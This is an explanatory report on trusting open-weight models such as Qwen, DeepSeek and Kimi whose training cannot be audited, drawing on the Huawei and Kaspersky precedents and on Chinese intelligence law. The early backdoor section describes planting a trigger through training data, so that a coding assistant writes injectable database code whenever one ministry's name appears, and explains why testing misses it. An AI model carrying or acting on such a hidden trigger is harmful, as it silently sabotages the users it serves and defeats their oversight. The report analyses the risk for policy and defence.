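# Trusting open-weight AI models whose training cannot be audited

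## What a user of someone else's model cannot see

An open-weight AI model is one whose learned numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer usually does not publish the training data or the full training recipe. Many of the most popular open-weight models in 2026 come from China: Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France also publish open-weight models. A company that downloads one gets a capable system at little cost, and can run it on its own servers (self-hosting) and adapt it to its own work, but cannot check what went into the training. Lawmakers, above all in the United States, fear that a model from a rival state could therefore carry behaviour that nobody outside the developer knows about.

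### What the file contains

Weights "encode what a trained model has learned" (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). They are numbers stored in large tables. DeepSeek-R1, which made its developer famous in January 2025, has 671 billion of them, according to *The ATOM Report*, a survey of open models (Lambert and Brand, 2026). It uses about 37 billion of those to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word).

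Nobody chooses these numbers one by one. Training starts from random values. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that really came next had probability *p*, the error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*, which is zero when the model was certain and right and grows as *p* shrinks. For every weight *w*, calculus then gives the slope of the loss, meaning how much *L* would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step downhill:

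*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The developer repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Later rounds adjust the same weights using example answers, or scores for answers, instead of raw text. Fine-tuning continues this training on an existing model with a smaller set of data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. The starting model is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative.

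Reading a model's weights is very different from reading source code, in which every line has a fixed meaning. A programmer who wants a program to treat one customer differently has to write an instruction to do so, and a reviewer can search the source code for the customer's name. A weight file has no such line. Each weight multiplies some intermediate value, the model adds up thousands of these products, and the same weight may play a part in answers about cookery, tax law and Python. A user generally has to run the model on a given input to find out what it does with it. The difference is one of degree, although a large one, because skilled programmers have hidden flaws in source code that reviewers missed, and researchers doing white-box testing can sometimes extract meaning from a model's internal activity as well as its outputs.

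Journalists and companies often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but the terms differ in meaning. Open-source software comes with the source code that its developers edit. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code. Downloaded weights alone resemble a compiled program that the owner may freely run and alter, but without the source. Lambert and Brand prefer "open-weight" as the precise term for any weights that the public can download, whatever the licence and however little else the developer discloses. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also treats open-weight AI and Open Source AI as separate categories. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that also publishes its training data, describes the release of weights as only one part of its open science.

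The customer of a closed model sees even less. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open weights allow more independent research and testing, and they give the safety research on DeepSeek-R1 as an example. A European firm can therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model more closely than a closed American one, though it cannot audit the training of either.

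### Backdoors and who could plant one

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone places in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. The trigger can be a word, phrase, date or situation.

Suppose a coding assistant writes secure code for everyone except one ministry's contractors. When a programmer asks for code to look up a user in a database, the assistant normally keeps the user's name separate from the database command, which is the standard safe method. If the file also contains the ministry's name, it pastes the user's name straight into the command. The code still works, but an attacker can now run database commands by typing them into the box meant for a name. A saboteur can plant this behaviour through ordinary training, by adding examples in which the ministry's name precedes flawed code and similar examples in which the name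 is absent and the code is secure. The downhill steps described above then fit the weights to both patterns.

A tester who never mentions the ministry will see only a good assistant, and no tester can try every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts a million billion different three-token sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, even if the tester recognised the flaw each time. A tester who guesses well, and starts with the names of ministries, does much better. But models often write insecure code by accident, so one bad answer is poor evidence of covert sabotage, meaning deliberate hidden behaviour that harms the user. A consistent difference between answers to prompts that name the ministry and answers to prompts that don't would be much better evidence, although it would still leave open whether anyone intended the difference.

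The developer is the most obvious party that could plant a backdoor, because it controls the training data, the objective and the final file. It might do so for its own reasons or on a government's orders. Confirming that the download is genuine does not protect against a dishonest developer, because the genuine file would contain the backdoor.

An outsider could also poison the training data. Developers gather trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Casper and colleagues call filtering data at this scale "deceptively difficult", partly because filters make mistakes. If the filters missed the poisoned pages, the developer would know no more about the backdoor than its users do. The developer's nationality is a poor guide to this risk, since the same page can end up in both American and Chinese training data.

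People often alter a published model and upload it again, which is normal and mostly useful. According to Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main public site for sharing models, independent developers accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of them adapt models or quantize them, which means rounding the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine. One of them could just as easily fine-tune a backdoor into Qwen and upload the result under a similar name. Casper and colleagues argue that long chains of modification, often across several jurisdictions, make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable. A user can detect an altered copy if the developer has published a fingerprint of the original file, but quantizing also changes the file, so a mismatch is weak evidence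 of tampering.

The American debate is mostly about the danger of a developer acting under a state's orders. Precautions against it may do nothing about the other two dangers, and vice versa.

### Four worries under one name

People who warn about backdoors usually raise other concerns too. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, told Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, that Chinese models "are trained by China's censorship regime and introduce hidden vulnerabilities" that put Americans' data at risk. His colleague Andrew Garbarino added the risk of long-term dependence on an adversary's technology, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. People also use the word "backdoor" in different senses. At a hearing on DeepSeek in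 April 2025, transcribed by Hendrix and Lennett (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte spoke of a "backdoor" to sensitive information. He meant the personal data that people type into the service, which is unrelated to triggers.

So there are four separate worries: hidden backdoors, data that travels abroad, political slant, and dependence on a supplier. Different evidence bears on each.

Whether data leaves the country depends mainly on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers, so its users need to consider network traffic, privacy policies and the law that governs those servers. A weight file on the user's own machine is a set of numbers and cannot open a connection by itself. The software around it can, as can any tools the user lets the model operate, but an administrator can inspect and restrict both. A 2025 House select committee report on DeepSeek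 blurred this distinction by covering the app's data transfers and the model's censorship in a single sentence, which is quoted in The Japan Times' *DeepSeek poses 'profound' security threat, U.S. house panel claims* (2025).

Political slant is the easiest of the four to study. Anyone can ask a model about Taiwan or Tiananmen in several languages and publish the questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. Refusals and slanted answers found this way are overt censorship, and they show that the developer shaped the model to suit a political authority. It is reasonable to count that as slight evidence about what else the developer might agree to, but it is not evidence of a hidden trigger.

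Dependence is a commercial and diplomatic question. Assessing it means looking at the cost of switching, the licence terms, the tools and engineers that gather around one family of models, and whether the next release will be available. Sharma considers dependence the largest of the stakes. She says the leverage lies in "being the supplier everyone must return to", and notes reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights. But she thinks the dependence is still shallow, because a ministry can switch to an American base model without much trouble. Even perfectly clean weights would not remove this worry, and if anything would strengthen it, because more people would adopt the model.

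Finding a trigger that reliably produces sabotage would be strong evidence that a model has a backdoor, but a clean test is much weaker evidence that it has none. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts all produce sound code, a user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar prompts would produce flawed code. The result doesn't cover the kinds of prompts that the test left out, and a competent saboteur would choose a trigger from among those. Training records and white-box testing provide more direct evidence. Laws and past conduct are useful evidence of a developer's motive and opportunity, but they don't show whether a particular file contains a backdoor. In November 2026 the two House committees published the results of their investigation and cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*,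 called the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and noted that any AI system can have hard-to-detect flaws. The committees' caution does apply to every developer's models, though some developers may be more likely than others to exploit the limits of these evaluations.

The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their outputs without permission, but that has little bearing on whether the developers sabotage their customers.

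### How many people use these models

Chinese models lead the open-weight field by most public counts, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what is counted. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. In their data, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. Hugging Face's own figure, also from March 2026, gives Chinese models 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis of the same site that put the Chinese share at 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American 15.8 per cent. These shares cover different periods and use different denominators. Developers with no clear country account for about half of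 all downloads in the site's history, so including or excluding them changes the shares a great deal.

Companies' own claims need even more care. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, but Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* gives 3 billion as the cumulative total.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour therefore adds to the total each time, while a bank that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up roughly three quarters of the downloads in their data, so the totals are a poor guide to the use of the large models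 that worry security officials most.

Derivatives are perhaps more telling, because they show Chinese weights in products with other names. The same Global Times article reports a South Korean study of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, of which 49.3 per cent had a Chinese base. According to a Chinese news summary of a Hugging Face report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these adaptations only convert the format or suit the model to a particular chip. Even so, an American label on a large open model is weak evidence that it was trained in America.

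Other figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. For the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models received 48 per cent of requests, against 40.3 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. The Chinese lead that week appears much larger when measured in tokens. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in Chinese state media, counts 86.7 trillion Chinese tokens and 19.0 trillion American ones out of 172 trillion. Part of the gap may be an artefact of incomplete national totals. For the week to 22 November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 111 trillion Chinese and 19 trillion American tokens out of 210 trillion. The other 80 trillion are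 not assigned to any country, apparently because the national totals cover only the nine most-used models.

The growth is real in any case. A year earlier, OpenRouter as a whole handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine. But Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude the vendors' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and self-hosted copies. Uren cites the House report's finding that 60 per cent of American users' token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report also warns that such data could "drastically understate" the true extent of use, since they don't include self-hosting.

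None of these counts shows what people use the models for, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) urges policymakers to start there. If Qwen turned out to contain a hidden trigger for a ministry's name, a hotel using it to translate menus would lose very little, but a contractor using it to write that ministry's login page could lose a great deal and might see no sign of it for years. It therefore makes more sense to judge whether a particular model can be trusted for a particular use than whether Chinese models, or open-weight models in general, are trustworthy. The cases can help show what would justify that trust when nobody outside the developer can audit the training.

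## Huawei and Kaspersky: earlier bans on foreign technology

When the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their findings on Chinese AI models in November 2026, their chairmen began with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. The committees fear the same sequence of events with AI models. Customers build a cheap foreign product that works well enough into their systems, and by the time Washington acts, removing it takes years and costs billions. The other precedent is Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company whose products the US government ordered off its own computers in 2017. In both cases the government acted without publicly proving that the company had planted a backdoor. The precedents are therefore most useful for judging how much suspicion a government needs before it acts and how much an inspection can settle.

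### Inspecting Huawei's code

The American case against Huawei and ZTE dates from October 2012, when Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, published *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications*. They argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to exploit telecom companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but it leaves open whether any exploitation had happened. ZTE complained, in a statement printed by Converge Digest, that the committee had focused on where vendors were located and neglected the security of their equipment. ZTE had an obvious interest in the matter, but a vendor's location is weak evidence about what is in its products. At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Bucci (2012), in *China Cyber Threat*, urged Congress to take important parts of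 the findings seriously but not to use them as an excuse for protectionism.

Britain chose to inspect Huawei's equipment, and in November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff (38 by the end of 2018) needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Huawei later opened laboratories in Germany and Belgium, but according to Fortune (2019) only network operators could use them, not intelligence agencies.

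The inspectors read source code, but telecom equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The inspectors could learn about the equipment by reading source code only if that code had produced the equipment's binary. To check this, they had to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. They called a match "binary equivalence" and allowed small differences that someone could explain.

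After eight years they still could not do this at any useful scale. The *Annual Report 2019* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019) described a trial with four products. Huawei managed a repeatable build of only one, a broadband product, and no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks couldn't accommodate. Builds were hard to repeat because the machines that compiled the code still held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the compilers were so old that they could produce different binaries from the same source. The board concluded that it could not be confident that the code its inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

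The inspectors evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. These included default passwords and memory errors in parts of the software that the public could reach, which attackers from any country could have exploited. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

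Within days, Huawei (2019) claimed that the board had confirmed that its equipment contained no backdoors, which goes well beyond what the board wrote. The NCSC gave its opinion only on the origin of the defects that the inspectors had found, and inspectors who cannot match the source code to the running binary cannot rule out a backdoor that exists only in the binary. The bad code is just as weak as evidence that Huawei was hiding something. A clever saboteur might well prefer a flaw that looks like carelessness, but careless programmers produce far more of these flaws than saboteurs do.

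In 2020, under pressure from the inspectors, Huawei supplied eight product builds whose source code they could link to the equipment in use, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. Huawei promised the same for everything it sold to British carriers from December 2020, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software. It had warned in 2019 that matching source code to binaries does not assure quality or security.

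According to the official account, American sanctions did more to end Huawei's role in Britain's 5G networks than anything inspectors found at the evaluation centre in Banbury. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed companies. In January 2020 the British government still allowed operators to use high-risk vendors under certain conditions, one of which, for Huawei, was that the evaluation centre continued its work. In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The NCSC worried that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some Huawei products, and in July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions also hampered the inspectors, and Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre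 into a separate company to keep it running. The British government accepted Huawei's equipment as long as it thought the inspectors could help keep the risk manageable, and it did not need proof of wrongdoing to change course when it began to doubt this.

In the United States, carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying Chinese equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later paid them to "rip and replace" it. Sharma recounts that Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion, then had to find another $3 billion as approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Six years on, the carriers have not finished. Sharma also notes that no case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor has been publicly confirmed. Governments may hold classified evidence, but on the public record, the inspectors proved that Huawei's engineering was poor, while the fear of deliberate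 sabotage was inferred from the company's home country and from laws such as China's intelligence law.

### Kaspersky and the standard of proof

Antivirus software has to be able to open, block or delete almost any file on a computer, so whoever controls the software can do great damage. In May 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six American intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky's products on their own computers, and all six said no. That September the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to remove the products. Its order, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it.

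In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge David Tatel (2018) wrote for a federal appeals court that DHS had three concerns: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law allowed the security services to compel the company's help and to intercept data crossing Russian networks, and antivirus software has broad access to the machines it protects. A department statement that MeriTalk quoted at the time put the access first. Kaspersky's connection with Russia set it apart from other antivirus companies, whose products have the same access. One expert told Congress that the Russian government could exploit the software without any willing help from the company. The law allowed DHS to act on any "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk, without having to show that Russia had done so.

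In its lawsuit, Kaspersky Lab stressed that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. That is the company's own account, but Tatel did not rely on any such breach either. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, had also said he was ready to let American officials examine the source code, according to a photograph caption in C4ISRNET's *DHS gives agencies 90 days to purge all Kaspersky products*. An examination would probably have settled little. Antivirus companies update their products constantly, so a clean version one week does not guarantee a clean version the next. The reviewers would also have had to match the source code to the running software, which the British inspectors had been unable to do. The code also would not have shown them what Russian agencies might demand or intercept.

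In December 2017 Congress turned the order into a statute and widened it. The DHS order had not covered Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. Congress barred federal use of anything Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part", starting in October 2018.

Kaspersky argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The court therefore had to decide whether the ban was a punishment, not whether the company had helped Russian spies. The main test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so out of proportion to the stated aim that the aim looked like a pretext. Tatel thought it was not, and in a passage quoted by Courthouse News he described the ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". He reasoned that Russia had the ability and the will to attack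 federal computers, that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, and that there was a "not insignificant probability" that its products could have compromised federal systems, with potentially grave harm. Congress did not have to wait until the harm was provable. Kaspersky had suggested milder measures, such as an expiry date or the ordinary procedure for excluding contractors, but Tatel replied that the ordinary procedure would have left existing copies of the software in place.

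Tatel's reasoning weighs a probability against a harm, and it is easy to write down, although he did not do so himself. Let *p* be the probability that keeping the product leads to a serious breach that a replacement would have avoided, *H* the harm from that breach and *C* the cost of switching. Removal is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*

If a breach would do $10 billion of damage and new antivirus software would cost $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach is enough to justify switching. If removal costs $5 billion, as it did with Huawei, the chance would have to be one in two. When switching is cheap, a government can be right to remove a product that is very probably clean, so the Kaspersky ban is poor evidence that the software was compromised.

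In 2024 the Department of Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or other cybersecurity products and services to anyone in the United States, according to a note the government later added to the 2017 order. Tatel had emphasised that the earlier ban left private companies and individuals free to buy whatever they liked. His ruling therefore supports a government's right to choose its own suppliers more strongly than it supports the 2024 ban or a similar ban on AI models.

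### Comparing equipment, antivirus and weights

The British inspectors could read Huawei's code but could not confirm that it was the code in use. A company that hosts its own copy of Qwen knows exactly which file it is running, but nobody can read that file as a programmer reads source code. The closest check to binary equivalence would be to repeat the training and compare the results, but only a few developers publish what that requires. An evaluation centre for Chinese models would need the training data and records as well as the weights. Even then there is little reason for optimism, because several dozen specialists with full access to readable code could give only "limited assurance" about Huawei.

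Downloaded weights have a large advantage over antivirus software and telecom equipment because they do not change. Antivirus software depends on updates from its vendor, and telecom equipment on its maker's patches and support, so a hostile vendor can wait to decide whom to attack. Alibaba cannot alter a copy of Qwen on somebody else's server. It also cannot read the prompts if the software around the model is offline, so the Russian interception that worried DHS has no counterpart. A saboteur would have to choose the target and the trigger before release, perhaps years before they were needed, and would leave the evidence in a file that researchers anywhere could study indefinitely.

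This protection weakens as the model gets more to do. An agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) may read e-mails and web pages, and anyone who knows the trigger could put it in one. If the agent can also edit files and run commands, its access starts to resemble that of antivirus software. Sharma mentions the American fear that Huawei equipment contained a wartime kill switch. An agent that reads incoming mail would be a better place for one than a model with no connection to the outside world. Customers who install each new release from the same developer also give that developer another chance to hide something in the model. And if somebody finds a flaw in a fixed file, the developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

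The committees make a stronger case when they say that models are harder to trace than equipment. An engineer can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The Kaspersky bans dealt with a smaller version of this problem. A statute that applied the phrase "in whole or in part" to Qwen would presumably cover its derivatives, but an agency could comply only if it knew which products contained them. The committees also assume that each derivative carries the original model's behaviour. That is plausible for much of what a model learns, but whether a particular backdoor survives further training has to be tested experimentally.

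Removing a model, once someone has found it, should be much easier than replacing telecom equipment. When Britain wanted an outdated operating system removed from its Huawei equipment, the company and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, often by sending someone to the site. Replacing a weight file needs no site visits, but it does mean repeating the fine-tuning and the tests, which the committees say can take months. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, that companies will, as always, overlook security in pursuit of a lower upfront cost. He may be right, but easy replacement affects the committees' argument in two ways. A smaller probability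 of sabotage is enough to justify avoiding a model in sensitive work, and it is less urgent to act now for fear of another $5 billion bill.

Sharma thinks the telecom analogy fails for the weight file, because a government cannot embargo or remove weights the way it can telecom equipment. She adds that a ban on downloading them might not be lawful, and that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchasing. She finds the analogy much stronger for the business around the weights. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit through ZTE to build a national network, and it later had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. ZTE had gained leverage over Ethiopia without a backdoor, and inspecting the company's code would not have revealed it.

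## China's intelligence law and the power to compel a developer

The American government banned Kaspersky partly because of Russian law, and critics of Chinese models make a similar argument about Chinese law. In April 2026 the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee on China wrote to Airbnb, which reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Citing the National Intelligence Law of 2017, they argued that China's system "strips firms like Alibaba of any practical ability to resist state demands". They are probably right that Alibaba could not refuse, but this would lead to a backdoor only if somebody ordered one, and the statutes are much better evidence for some kinds of order than for others.

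### What the laws require

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020). Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks dismissal, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

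The law also contains limits, at least on paper. The agencies must respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations, they may not exceed their powers, and anyone may report them if they do. Article 11 describes their task fairly narrowly, as gathering information about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's national security and interests. But "interests" is a broad word, and Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary means at home and abroad.

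Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give police and national security agencies "technical support and assistance", according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek is clearly a network operator when it runs its chatbot, but less clearly one when it publishes a weight file. Article 24 forbids providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs, but the law applies to networks within China, so the ban probably does little to protect a German company running Qwen in Frankfurt.

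Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through a strict approval procedure. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that China's recent security laws give the government "expanded legal grounds for accessing and controlling data" that American firms hold in China.

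Rules on software vulnerabilities, also from 2021, require makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. It is unclear whether these rules cover a flaw in a model's weights. If they do, Chinese officials could learn about an accidental weakness in Qwen before its foreign users did and exploit it without ordering anyone to create one.

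The 2023 measures on generative AI directly regulate what models produce. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, explains that providers must adhere to "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages national unity. She says that in practice, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's answers.

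### Data, operations and sabotage

A Chinese agency could ask a developer to hand over data it already holds, help with an intelligence operation, or build a hidden flaw into its own model. American critics often cite the same few words of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as the legal basis for all three.

Chinese law strongly supports a demand for data. Article 16 of the Intelligence Law lets officers with the right papers examine and take relevant files, and the data and cybersecurity laws also support such demands. DeepSeek would struggle to find legal grounds for withholding a foreign user's prompts. In the letter to Airbnb, the legal argument appears in a passage about companies that send prompts to a model over the internet. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, also cites the law most directly when discussing data that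 reaches servers in China. He treats planted backdoors separately, as a problem with AI in general. He notes that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on computers they control, so the developer has no prompts to hand over.

There is also a good case that the law can compel a developer to help with an operation, although it depends more on interpretation. Besides the general power in Article 14, the law allows agencies to entrust work to outside organisations, to requisition vehicles, communication equipment and buildings, and to install their own equipment. For example, an agency might ask Moonshot's engineers which kinds of prompt make Kimi write bad code. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the duty to help extends to offensive spying. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has argued that intelligence work under the law must be defensive, and Article 11 favours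 this reading. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw signs that the drafters wanted to shift people's obligations from defence to offence, an interpretation that Article 10 favours.

Support for a power to order sabotage is much weaker. None of these laws expressly allows an agency to make a company hide a flaw in something it sells or gives away. An agency would have to infer that power from the phrase "support, assistance or cooperation". That reading is possible because Article 14 does not restrict the kind of help, and the agency itself presumably decides what is necessary. But the drafters described other intrusions in some detail, including the compensation an agency owes for losses when it requisitions property, and did not mention this one.

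The generative AI measures are better evidence that the Chinese state can change how a model behaves. Their effects also reach foreign users. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot, fine-tuned from Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. But the measures are public rules that every provider of a public service in China must follow, and anyone can observe the results, so they are weak evidence about whether the state would secretly order one company to harm selected customers.

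### The Huawei opinion and its critics

Lawyers argued over most of these questions when Huawei was under suspicion. In May 2018 the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun wrote an opinion commissioned by Huawei, which submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission. Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law protected Huawei from being used for state hacking, and that the Intelligence Law did not apply to the company's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

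In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) disagrees about the law's reach. She finds nothing in it that would stop a Chinese parent company from telling its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. This disagreement matters for a telecom company with staff in dozens of countries, but hardly at all for Qwen or DeepSeek, whose developers are based in China.

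Huawei also hired Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review Zhong Lun's work. Huawei's publicity in Poland presented the review as independent legal advice. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law. Sinopsis adds that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. A firm in that position could hardly write that the Communist Party ignores the law when it suits the Party. That is a good reason to discount Zhong Lun's silence on this point, but the firm's reading of the statutes could still be right.

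Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, found the opinion unconvincing in his March 2019 reply, *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei* (Clarke, 2019). According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he thought China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. The opinion relies on legal limits to the agencies' power, but such limits protect a company only if somebody will enforce them against the security services. Clarke acknowledged that another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, had largely supported Huawei's position.

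In a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, says he thinks the text is weaker than its reputation. He finds it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. The article has no penalty of its own, since the law punishes obstruction but not a mere failure to help, and the words "in accordance with law" may bring in other statutes, including the one on personal data. But Daum says that Chinese companies would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist whatever the statute said.

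So Daum is close to Zhong Lun on the wording and to Clarke on what would happen in practice. Carlsson agrees with him about the practice, writing that refusing is difficult because of power relations and custom, not any statute, and that the 2017 law mostly confirmed what already happened. The Party also has channels inside companies. Doshi (2024) told a Senate committee that Chinese law requires companies to maintain Party cells, which are meant to align a company's activities with the state's objectives.

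This seems right, and it makes Article 7 less important than either side of the Huawei dispute assumed. If Beijing repealed the Intelligence Law, nobody should trust Qwen much more as a result. Critics of Chinese models do not need the statute to argue that Alibaba would obey, and they cannot treat it as evidence that Chinese products became less trustworthy after 2017. The lack of public cases in which a developer obeyed or refused such an order is also weak evidence either way, because the people involved would have to keep quiet about both.

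### Whether Beijing would want a backdoor

The point about obedience can be put more exactly. Leave aside backdoors that a developer plants on its own initiative. The probability that a model contains one on the state's orders is then

*P*(backdoor) = *P*(order) × *P*(compliance | order)

where the last term is the probability that the developer complies if it receives an order. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Beijing orders a backdoor in a particular model. If developers managed to refuse half the time, the probability of a backdoor would be 1 in 200. If no developer could ever refuse, it would be 1 in 100. These numbers are only illustrations, but in this example even a perfect legal argument no more than doubles the estimate, and it can never raise it above the probability of an order. The two terms are not quite independent, because a government is more likely to give an order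 that it expects people to obey. Still, most of the disagreement ought to be about whether Beijing would give the order.

The developer has an obvious reason not to want a backdoor in its model. Customers who found a state-ordered backdoor in Qwen would probably abandon it, and many would drop DeepSeek and Kimi too. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that the mere publication of Article 7 led foreign targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies generally. A proven backdoor would presumably do far more damage. Beijing would also lose whatever influence it gains from the world's reliance on Chinese models, and thousands of people would already have copies of the file containing the evidence.

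This argument applies reasonably well to a crude backdoor that affects many users, but less well to a narrow one. The developer loses business only if somebody finds the backdoor and can show that it was deliberate, and the developer can deny intent if the flaw looks like ordinary bad code. The state might also value access to one foreign ministry more than Alibaba's overseas revenue, since any lost revenue would hurt Alibaba first.

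Commercial incentives may not be enough to stop a state from planting a flaw in a product. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that sold rigged machines to foreign governments for decades. The company would have faced ruin if its customers had found proof, yet the operation continued. The case is not a close match for Alibaba, because Crypto AG was owned by intelligence agencies, but it shows that a state can consider a hidden flaw worth the risk to a successful product. However, an intelligence agency can also get into a ministry through methods such as phishing and bribery, which don't require it to guess years ahead which model the ministry will use.

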